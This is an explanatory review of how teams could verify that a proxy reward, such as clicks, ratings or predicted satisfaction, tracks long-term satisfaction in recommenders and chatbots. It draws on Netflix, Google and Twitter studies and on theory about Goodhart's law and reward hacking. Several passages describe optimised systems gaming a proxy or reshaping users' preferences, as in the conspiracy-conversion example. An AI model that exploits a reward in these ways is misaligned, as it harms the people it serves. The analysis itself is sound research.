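# How to verify that a proxy reward tracks long-term human satisfaction

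## What a proxy reward is and what verifying one would mean

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, posts or products to show a person. Most of these systems learn from data. Engineers define a numerical score, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that its choices earn the highest score possible. The companies that run these systems often say they want users to still be satisfied months later, but nobody can observe that outcome during training. Engineers therefore use a proxy reward, a score they can observe quickly and use in place of the outcome they want. They build it from signals such as clicks, completed films or thumbs-up. Chatbots learn in a similar way from ratings people give right after reading an answer.

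Verifying a proxy reward means having good grounds, before and during its use, to believe that a system that earns more of it also serves people better over months. Researchers disagree about how to define and measure this long-term satisfaction, but a proxy needs verifying under any of their definitions. Netflix has described its practice in some detail, and its example introduces most of the vocabulary.

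### How Netflix builds a reward

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, a standard machine learning setting in which a system repeatedly picks one action and sees only that action's result. A member's visit is the context, the titles on display are the action, and the member's reaction is the feedback. Some feedback is immediate (a skip, a play, a thumbs-up) and some is delayed (finishing a series, renewing the subscription). The policy is the rule for choosing what to show in each context. A reward function turns the feedback into a number, and training uses historical data to search for the policy with the highest expected reward.

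Retention, the share of members who keep their subscription, is Netflix's north star metric, the long-term measure that a company treats as its goal. Pan and colleagues call it impractical to optimise for retention alone, even though it looks like the natural reward, since satisfied people should stay. One reason is that a monthly subscription yields about one renewal decision per account per month, and the policy may have made hundreds of choices in that time. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, had the same problem at Google when they tried to optimise for people returning to a platform. Such events are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

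*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) uses a small model to show how weak the connection can be. In the model, "Chocolate" items engage people at once but wear down their engagement later, and "Kale" items do the reverse. Satisfaction depends on p, a running total of good recommendations minus bad ones. Older items count for less by a factor β at each step, so p always lies between −1/(1−β) and 1/(1−β). Showing Kale instead of Chocolate once changes p by 2, which is a fraction 1−β of that range, or one per cent if β is 0.99. With some noise added, the expected long-run values of the two choices became practically indistinguishable at many levels of satisfaction. The model is an illustration and does not describe a particular service, but it shows why a system that learned from retention alone would need a great deal of data to detect that Kale was better.

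So Netflix trains on a proxy reward, which Pan and colleagues write as

r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb).

Suppose a proxy reward, with weights invented for this example, gives 1 point for playing a title, 2 more for finishing it and 3 more for a thumbs-up. A member who plays a recommended series, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up then contributes 6 points, and a member who opens it and leaves contributes 1. The simplest proxy, the click-through rate, counts 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so both members get the same score. Pan and colleagues consider it a strong baseline, and adequate where the click is itself the goal, as in some advertising, but warn that optimizing it too hard promotes clickbait.

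Netflix develops f through a four-stage loop it calls reward engineering. A team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour signals satisfaction, writes a proxy reward based on it, trains a new policy on that proxy and runs an A/B test.

An A/B test is a randomised experiment. Netflix randomly assigns some members to the new policy and leaves others on the old one. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ on average only in the policy, so the gap between their outcomes estimates the treatment effect, which is the difference a change makes to an outcome compared with what would have happened without it. Usage logs are not a reliable way to estimate this effect because of confounding, where a common cause makes two quantities move together although neither affects the other. For example, someone with many free evenings will watch more films and will also be more likely to keep the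 subscription, so the logs would show viewing and retention rising together even if extra viewing did nothing for retention.

### Late feedback and misleading scores

Even the proxy reward depends partly on feedback that arrives late. A member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take weeks to finish it, and many members never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If Netflix waited for all the feedback, its policy would become outdated, which does the most damage with new titles. Pan and colleagues therefore use a separate model to predict the missing completions and thumbs from what the member has done so far, and the proxy reward combines observed and predicted feedback. They concede that the reward still rests only on observed behaviour. Predicting the feedback lets the team reason about a simple function of thumbs instead of a complicated function of early viewing patterns.

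However, the prediction step relies on the relationship between early viewing and later thumbs staying the same. The model learned that relationship from members using an earlier policy. If a new policy changes it, for example by getting people to start shows they would once have skipped, the predicted thumbs will be wrong and the new policy will train on the errors.

Offline and online metrics can diverge, and this is the problem most relevant to verification. Teams compute offline metrics on historical data, for instance by measuring how well a model ranks the titles that members went on to play above the titles they ignored. Online metrics come from live members in an A/B test. Pan and colleagues report that better input data or a better model architecture often improves the offline metrics while the online metrics stay flat or fall. They usually attribute this to a proxy that is not fully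 aligned with long-term satisfaction, so a model can score higher on the proxy reward while leaving members worse off.

Netflix had met the problem earlier. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes large offline gains from neural networks that sometimes vanished in A/B tests and in rare cases turned into losses. According to the article, the link between a proxy such as plays and the outcome of interest may not hold in certain ranges. A more powerful model is more likely to reach those ranges because it solves the problem it is given more accurately, even when that is the wrong problem. Small changes in the definition of the training objective could also greatly change what members saw, so a proxy that closely resembles a successful one may lead to a quite different policy.

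### What trial and error leaves open

Netflix works by trial and error, as even experts commonly do when designing reward functions, according to Shi and Knox's *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). One advantage of this practice is that a policy has to pass a randomised experiment before it reaches all members. But the experiment evaluates the policy, and a team learns much less from it about whether the proxy can be trusted.

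When a test fails, the hypothesis about behaviour, the weights in f, or the predictions of missing feedback may have been wrong. The historical data may not resemble the people who now use the service, a mismatch that Steck and colleagues list among the causes of the disparity. The test may also have been too small or too short to detect a real gain. All of these produce the same lack of measured improvement. Pan and colleagues recommend refining the proxy until it suits the improved model and the online metrics turn positive. This is often sensible engineering, but it assumes that the proxy was at fault.

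A passed test covers only the policy that the team tested, with the model, catalogue and members at the time. Retraining with a stronger model on the same proxy produces a new policy, and the old result may not hold for it. Testing many proxies also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If a worthless proxy has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a team that tries twenty of them has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰).

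The metric used in an A/B test can also be questioned, because a test that lasts weeks cannot observe satisfaction after many months. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes tests that focus on retention and medium-term engagement, but engagement is itself a proxy. Netflix partly addresses this problem with holdouts, in which a randomly chosen group goes without a change for months or years so that long-term effects can be measured. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that the company periodically runs such tests on a small fraction of members to measure the joint effect of several changes to its recommendations. A good result would support the changes as a group, but it would be hard to attribute to any one proxy.

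Pan and colleagues close with open questions. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, thenote.app's unsigned digest of their post, lists three: how to learn the proxy automatically, how long to wait for delayed feedback, and how to use reinforcement learning (training that takes account of how present choices affect later ones) to bring recommendations closer to long-term satisfaction. All three concern building a better proxy, not how a team would know that it had one, and a proxy learned automatically from logs would inherit any confounding in them. Shi and Knox offer a more orderly procedure for choosing the terms of a reward from a graph of causes and effects, but they assume that designers can determine the causal relations, and determining them is most of the difficulty when the goal is satisfaction over months.

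### Three things "tracks" can mean

When a team says that its proxy tracks satisfaction, it may be making any of three claims.

1. The correlation claim: people with higher proxy scores are more satisfied.
2. The intervention claim: changes that raise the proxy raise satisfaction.
3. The optimisation claim: this stays true when engineers train a system to maximise the proxy.

For a policy π, let R(π) be the average proxy reward it earns and S(π) the average long-term satisfaction of the people who use it. The correlation claim compares people under a single policy. The intervention claim is that, for any change from π to π′ within some set of changes, S(π′) > S(π) whenever R(π′) > R(π). The optimisation claim is that S(π*) > S(π₀), where π* is the policy that training finds by pushing R as high as it can, and π₀ is the reference policy, the one in use when the team compared the proxy with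 the true outcome.

The correlation claim can hold while the intervention claim fails. Suppose half the members of a service love film. They click on ten recommendations a week, and 95 per cent of them are satisfied after six months. The other half click on two, and 75 per cent of them are satisfied. Members who click more are therefore more likely to be satisfied. Now the service replaces accurate artwork with misleading pictures. Every member clicks once more a week and regrets it, and satisfaction drops by one percentage point in each half. Average clicks rise from 6 to 7, while average satisfaction falls from 85 to 84 per cent. An analyst who checks the logs afterwards will still find that heavy clickers are more satisfied, because love of film drives both clicks and satisfaction.

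A live experiment has shown short-term and long-term measures moving apart. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an A/B test on a shelf of recommended shows, in which the new algorithm drew on early signs of whether people would stay with a show. Measured over 60 days and per recommendation displayed, the number of active days rose by 7 per cent, and both the minutes spent and the number of return days rose by more than 10 per cent. The number of shows that people newly discovered, the short-term measure, fell slightly. A team that judged the algorithm by discoveries would have thrown it out. (Sixty days of activity is still engagement, and people can be active without being satisfied.)

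The step from intervention to optimisation fails for a different reason. Suppose the catalogue has titles that match a member's taste, which draw 10 clicks per 100 showings, and titles that match poorly, which draw 4. Each of those clicks leaves the member one unit better off. A few other titles have misleading artwork. They draw 15 clicks per 100 showings, and each click leaves the member one unit worse off. The reference policy never shows them.

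| Policy | What it shows | Clicks per 100 showings | Benefit to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | half good matches, half poor | 7 | +7 |
| Improved matching | 70% good matches, 30% poor | 8.2 | +8.2 |
| Perfect matching | good matches only | 10 | +10 |
| Trained to maximise clicks | misleading titles only | 15 | −15 |

When the quality of matching changes, more clicks always mean more benefit, so the intervention claim is true of these changes, and a team could confirm it in any number of randomised experiments. But when the team then trains a policy on clicks, the policy switches to the misleading titles and members lose out. The team could not have predicted this from the earlier experiments, because none of them included the misleading titles.

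A designer who makes an ordinary product change, such as altering the matching, has some reason besides the proxy score to expect an improvement. Training, however, selects a policy because its proxy score is high, so it favours policies whose scores overstate what people get. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same idea to define reward hacking, as a correlation between proxy and true reward that holds under a reference policy but breaks down under optimisation. The result is over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true outcome gets worse.

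Evidence for the correlation claim is the easiest to collect, and companies use it when they need evidence for the optimisation claim. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a large language model. Its rewards include estimates of how strongly a short-term event correlates with long-term outcomes, and training gives more weight to events with higher estimates. These are learned from historical data because the long-term metrics are noisy and late. The estimates come from reward models that Netflix already had, but the ranker trained on them is new. They may be good, but a correlation in past data describes how members behaved under past policies, and Steck and colleagues had already found at Netflix that a more powerful model can break a link that held for simpler ones.

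The three claims require different evidence. A team can establish the correlation claim with logs and a decent measure of satisfaction. For the intervention claim, it needs either randomised experiments that run long enough to measure the long-term outcome or an argument for using early measurements in place of late ones. One such argument relies on the surrogacy assumption, the assumption that a change affects the long-term outcome only in ways that the early measurements capture. For the optimisation claim, the team needs either a mathematical guarantee that limits how far training can make the proxy and the outcome diverge, or tests of the policies that training produces. It needs to repeat those tests whenever training changes the policy in ways that the earlier tests did not cover.

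## What long-term satisfaction could mean and how surveys measure it

All three claims compare the proxy with long-term satisfaction, so a team has to define that term before testing any of them. Companies and researchers have proposed at least five definitions: whether people keep using a service, how they rate an experience at the time, how they rate it later, what they prefer on reflection, and how they score on well-being scales. The same change to a service can look good by one definition and bad by another.

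### Five candidate targets

Netflix targets retention, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of its recommender, says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But someone may keep a subscription out of habit or because a child uses it, and someone whose problem an app has solved may cancel happily. Retention also changes only when someone's decision to stay or leave changes, so members can become much less satisfied without affecting it.

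Chatbot developers mostly rely on immediate ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and pick the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Position*, a paper on chatbots and well-being (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), accepts that this works when people can judge success immediately, such as when they ask for working code. It works less well for advice. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend and is told they were right may rate the answer highly and then never repair the friendship.

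A later rating can take such consequences into account. Anderson and colleagues include reduced regret among the outcomes they would reward, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret as a check on platforms. But regret is a poor target on its own. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that a person who avoids a platform altogether has no use to regret.

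The Knight-Georgetown Institute favours the preferences people hold on reflection. It would ideally infer these from the controls and settings people choose, but only a fraction of users ever use them. Reflective preferences can be more or less favourable than ratings given at the time. For example, a person may be glad to have a demanding documentary in their queue but give it a low rating while watching it.

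Well-being scales measure how a person's life is going, not what they think of the service. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. By this definition, an athlete who feels terrible during a hard training session may still be better off for it. These scales can miss things that people value, because people get used to improvements and their scores may return to the old level even if they would hate to lose the service.

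Since the targets can disagree, a team should choose one before it sees any results, or one of the five may improve by luck.

### Why usage does not settle what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues show how a platform can misread its users even if its only goal is to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away.

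Their model splits a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's gains as real benefit. The person views items one after another, and three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

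Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. Until the reflective self has had enough, the person views 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self may then prolong the session by another p/(1−p) items on average. These cost W each and give nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

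The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows the formulas' results for invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderately moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
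| As moreish as people will put up with | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

More interesting content and moderately moreish content both lengthen the session from 5 items to 6, but the more interesting content raises the benefit while the moreish content lowers it. A platform that sees only session lengths cannot tell the two apart. If it keeps making content more moreish because sessions keep growing, people eventually gain nothing from their visits. This decline doesn't show up in retention beforehand, because in the model people keep visiting until the benefit drops below zero and then quit abruptly.

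Usage and benefit can diverge even without moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the longest sessions and the greatest benefit come from different content, the content with the longest sessions either is more moreish or keeps people for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos that replaces one short, clear video. They also show that maximising session length is nearly harmless when little of the content is moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

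A platform needs other data to find out whether it meets those conditions. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that people with something better to do are staying away. It can insert breaks into the feed and see whether people leave once they are no longer scrolling on impulse. It can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the moderately moreish row, for example, people want 5 items and view 6. It can also ask how satisfied they are after each session. The model implies that as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater than p.

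Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022) in which researchers induced people to stop using social media. Those people appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. We would expect this if many people were near the bottom of the table. But these experiments compare having a service with not having it, so a team cannot use them to determine whether one proxy produces better recommendations than another.

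### Surveys and the people who do not answer

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, describes how Google researchers used surveys on a large commercial recommendation platform. The platform picks an item from a user's recent history and asks how satisfying it was, on a scale from one to five. The researchers analysed more than two million interactions that users had rated. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it quite differently, so the ratings add information that viewing data doesn't contain.

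Only about 2 per cent of people respond, and the platform cannot ask about everything, so only one interaction in thousands has a rating. Most answers are favourable, perhaps because people tend to reply about things they liked. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose half of all interactions are satisfying, and people answer 3 per cent of surveys about those and 1 per cent of surveys about the rest. The overall response rate is then 2 per cent, as at Google, but 75 per cent of the answers report satisfaction. The bias matters less for a comparison between two policies if people's habits of answering stay the same under both, but a new policy may change those habits. If it annoys dissatisfied users so much that they start ignoring surveys, the average rating goes up.

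To fill the gaps, Christakopoulou and colleagues train a neural network on the answered surveys to predict how each user would have rated each item. Ratings of four and five count as satisfying, and lower ratings as unsatisfying. Because unfavourable answers are scarce, the researchers give them extra weight in training (three or five times worked best), then adjust the predictions to match the mix of answers they received. This corrects for the imbalance in the data but not for the people who never replied. In the invented example, the adjustment would bring the predictions back to 75 per cent satisfied, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

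The recommender's reward is then engagement multiplied by the predicted probability of satisfaction, or zero if that probability falls below 0.75. In a randomised test of more than a month, the researchers compared this system with one rewarded for engagement alone. Five-star answers rose by 0.48 per cent, and one-star and two-star answers fell by 1.89 per cent. Because they had so few answers, the researchers relied mainly on a metric that combined engagement with a separate model's predictions of satisfaction for every interaction. On this metric, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 per cent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent.

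Both models predict the answers of people who respond to surveys, so they may share the same bias. Dislikes fell by 1.11 per cent and dismissals by 3.03 per cent, which is more convincing evidence because the researchers had kept both behaviours out of the network that fills in missing ratings. Together these results make it likely that people were somewhat happier with what they watched or read. However, they concern reactions to recent items, not satisfaction over many months.

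In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an outside team (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used surveys to check Twitter's ranking system directly. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

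Readers rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preference moved in opposite directions. Readers also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious with the algorithm, and anger increased the most. Milli and colleagues had predicted an increase in happiness but a decrease in the other three emotions, reasoning that platforms test for retention and people return to what makes them feel good.

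The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A recommender meant to reduce political hostility would need to use more than stated preferences.

The audit compared the two feeds at only one point in time, and participants rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is unlike ordinary browsing. They were crowd workers willing to install the extension, and they were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit is good evidence that engagement can conflict with what people say they want, but much weaker evidence of how large that conflict is for other people.

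### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Surveys are scarce and behaviour is plentiful, so it would help to infer from behaviour alone how much people value things. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start from an "anchor", a signal whose meaning they think they know. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button under a notification and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They then used it to infer how clicks, replies and other behaviour relate to value.

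A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose Twitter's algorithm sends 1,000 notifications.

1. Assume that people value half of them, so 500 are wanted and 500 unwanted.
2. Estimate how often people click on each kind. Twitter has also sent some notifications at random. Assume that all of these were unwanted. If people clicked on 10 per cent of them, that is the click rate for unwanted notifications. If people clicked on 30 per cent of the algorithm's notifications, they must have clicked on 50 per cent of the wanted ones. The 300 clicks then consist of 250 on wanted notifications and 50 on unwanted ones.
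3. Bring in the anchor. Suppose people pressed "See less often" on 20 of the 300 clicked notifications. All 20 were unwanted by assumption, so people press the button on 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, of the unwanted notifications they click.
4. Apply that rate to another behaviour. Suppose people replied to 100 of the 300 tweets and pressed the button on 4 of those. At a rate of 40 per cent, 4 presses imply 10 unwanted tweets. The other 90 were wanted, so a reply indicates value with probability 0.9.

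The full method does this for many behaviours at once, using a diagram of which behaviours depend on which. It makes three formal assumptions about the anchor. First, pressing the button must give information about value whatever else the person did. Second, no other recorded behaviour may depend on the button. Third, once someone has pressed the button, knowing whether they clicked first must give no further information about value. The fourth step also assumes that people who reply to an unwanted tweet are as likely to press the button as people who click on one without replying, which may well not hold for angry replies.

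Some of the inputs are guesses. Milli and colleagues assumed that people valued half of the algorithm's notifications and none of the random ones, and they call this part of the method heuristic. If people in the invented example had valued one in ten of the random notifications, a reply would score 0.95 on the same logs. Milli and colleagues also warn that if engineers have trained the algorithm on clicks, people may click on its notifications more often for reasons unrelated to value. The method is therefore least reliable on the logs of a system that has already over-optimised clicks.

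With three days of Twitter data, the method gave a click a value of 0.65, following a link 0.84 and a reply 0.93. An earlier version of the diagram had given a click only 0.32, below the starting assumption of 0.5, which implied that clicking was a sign of dislike. This happened because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it, and the diagram had no arrow for that. The scores became plausible after the researchers added one. But they judged the diagrams partly by whether the scores looked right, so plausible scores are weak evidence that the final version is correct. They propose comparing the scores with survey answers but do not report having done so. "See less often" is also a judgement on a single notification soon after it arrives, so the method as used measures something closer to a rating at the time than to long-term satisfaction.

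### When the system changes the person

A recommender or chatbot may change a person's preferences over months, but the methods so far treat those preferences as fixed and measurable by a survey or a button. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a cognitive state θ to the standard mathematical model of a system that makes a series of decisions. This state includes anything that affects how a person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the person may later judge the same action differently.

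Designers must then choose whose judgement counts. If R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t, two natural choices are

initial preferences: R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₀, 1) + R(θ₀, 2) + …

current preferences: R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + R(θ₂, 2) + …

where θ₀ is the person's state at the start and θₜ is their state at step t.

A person's initial and current preferences can differ greatly, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. The assistant should urge him on and keep him writing if it is judged by his initial preferences, but doing so would be a failure by his current preferences, because once he is a poet he gives each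 further step a score of −10. More data about Derek would not resolve this conflict, since both sets of preferences are his.

One reason to judge each moment by the preferences a person holds at the time is that they are the one living the life, but doing so can reward a system for changing those preferences. In a second example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more steps a system that maximises the total score will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly work this way, because each click reflects the person's state at that moment.

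Asking people at the end does not help either, because the converted Bob would approve of his own conversion. Maximising final ratings therefore further favours converting him. High satisfaction after six months may mean that a service has served people well, or that it has changed what they are satisfied with. A team can look for the difference by asking people at the start what they hope to get from the service and comparing their later ratings with those hopes. If the two agree, the team has a stronger case that the service has served people well, but if they disagree, it faces Derek's problem and has to make a value judgement.

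Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. One of their own proposals allows the system to influence people only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. That rules out converting Bob. But when the versions disagree strongly enough, the system can only do nothing, and a therapy chatbot or tutor that never influences anyone is of little use. They find that every rule either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical.

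### The case for well-being and two objections

One response is to measure how people's lives go instead of asking what they prefer. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, argues that current training wrongly treats what people prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. It reviews possible long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of agency. In one study it cites, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Ratings of individual answers would probably have shown that the AI was helping, but not that the specialists were losing expertise.

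The effects can also differ between people. According to Denton and colleagues, AI companions can improve well-being and reduce loneliness for people who already have a moderate social network, but long use also carries a risk of emotional dependence. An average well-being score could hide both the benefit and the risk. Denton and colleagues also say that training methods are not the only cause of the harms they describe, so a fall in well-being among a chatbot's users would not by itself show that its proxy reward caused it.

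Anderson and colleagues propose, more specifically, that chatbot companies offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, measured by outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards a person's goals. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots but their well-being did not improve.

Training for well-being can be paternalistic, since the company has to decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues would make the mode optional and let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. These safeguards answer much of the objection, but they bring back the question of which preferences should count. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any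 future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to order fast food anyway. An assistant that she can always overrule would follow her current preferences, even though she asked for help because she did not trust them.

Measurement is the more practical difficulty. Anderson and colleagues say that validated questionnaires exist for several of the outcomes they care about, but a company has to contact people again weeks or months later, when much else will have happened in their lives. A change to a chatbot or a feed is likely to shift scores only slightly. If it raised average well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, a randomised test would need about 39,000 completed questionnaires in each group to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect and 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. At the 2 per cent response rate of Google's surveys, the company would have to invite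 nearly two million people per group, and those who replied might not be typical of the rest.

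## Mathematical results on when maximising a proxy raises the true reward

Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, so a team would like a theorem guaranteeing that any policy that earns more proxy reward also serves people better. The known theorems treat long-term satisfaction as a true reward, a score that depends on the situation and on what the system does in it. They differ in how closely the proxy must match that score. As before, R(π) is the average proxy reward a policy π earns, and S(π) is its average true reward.

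### Proxies that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy R and a true reward S hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that R(π′) > R(π) but S(π′) < S(π). If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Unhackability is almost the intervention claim, extended to every policy the system could follow.

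If a system may follow any policy, almost no proxy guarantees that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy with this guarantee unhackable, and prove that it must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. Policies that choose at random make the condition this strict. Suppose a service can recommend title A, B or C, which are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a member, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. The proxy ranks the titles correctly, but a policy that always shows B scores 4 on the proxy and has a true value of 6, while a policy that tosses a coin between A and C averages 5 on both. Switching from B to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers satisfaction. If A stays at 10 and C at 0, the proxy must score B at 6, its true value, to rule out every harmful switch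 between B and a random mix of A and C.

The theorem covers any set that contains some policy together with all small variations on it, so it still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random.

By contrast, a finite list of policies always has some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. If the service can only show A always, B always or C always, the proxy above is safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a proxy that omits rooms is unhackable as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single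 room it counts.

To confirm that a proxy is unhackable on a list of policies, a team would have to know how the true reward ranks those policies. A team that knew this could pick the best policy without the proxy.

### What a proxy leaves out

Most proxies for satisfaction omit something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled such omissions in 2020, and Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* restates and criticises their results. In the model, several features describe the state of the world, and people value more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The proxy includes only some of the features. As optimisation approaches the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used for it could instead increase a feature the proxy includes.

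Neth's example has two features, x and y, and the true value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone. We can read x as what a member enjoys at the time and y as what they gain from it later. The table shows one possible path of optimisation.

| State | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All spare resources spent on x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
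| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Best possible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true value, from 4 to 6. The last quarter-point increase in x then reduces y by two points, and the true value falls to 4.25. A team that started at 4 would still end slightly better off, but one that started with 3 of each would have dropped from 6.

Neth uses this dependence on the starting point to criticise the original theorem, which shows that the harm can be as large as you like only if the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It requires some omitted feature to matter so much that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. When this holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

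A verifier would need to list what the proxy omits and judge, for each item, whether gains elsewhere could make up for losing it completely. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, not an exact scale of satisfaction. However, the result describes where optimisation ends up, not how soon it gets there. Neth suggests stopping when things visibly get worse, which is sensible when the damage shows quickly. But if satisfaction takes six months to observe, a team that retrains every month will have trained about six more policies before it sees the first decline.

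### Low average error

Some proxies predict the true reward, such as a Google network that predicts how users would rate items. Teams usually judge such a network by its average error on held-out ratings. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small average error does not ensure a small loss of true reward once a policy has trained on the predictions. The average covers only items that the old policy showed people, and training favours items whose predicted ratings are too high.

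Suppose the old policy shows 1,000 titles equally often. The network predicts the ratings of 999 titles perfectly, and the highest of these is 4.5 out of 5. It predicts a 5 for the remaining title, which people would rate 1. The average error is only 4/1,000, or 0.004 points. But a policy that maximises the predicted rating will show only the bad title, so people will get a title they rate 1 instead of one they rate 4.5.

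If the old policy shows each title with probability at least p and the proxy's average error is e, the loss from maximising the proxy is at most e/p. With 1,000 titles, p is at most 0.001, so a team that wants this bound to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1 points needs an average error of at most 0.0001, far smaller than any realistic survey could confirm. The team would do better to measure the error on the titles the new policy will show, by collecting fresh ratings of those with the highest predictions.

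### Rewards for steps towards a goal

In that example, the network was badly wrong about one title. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a policy can fail completely even if the proxy is only slightly wrong. Engineers and raters often give credit for something because of what it leads to, such as finishing a lesson, which helps someone learn a language. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating instrumental goals (means) with terminal goals (ends).

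Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate goal worth −1 because reaching it takes effort, and a final goal worth a large amount M. In the first two states, the system can move or stay. A move out of the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. A move from the intermediate goal always leads to the final goal, and from there the system returns to the common state.

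Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, and let the proxy be correct except that it gives the intermediate goal +1 instead of −1. A system that always moves completes a cycle in 102 steps on average, spending 100 in the common state and one at each goal.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | (100 − 1)/102 = 0.97 | (100 + 1)/102 = 0.99 |
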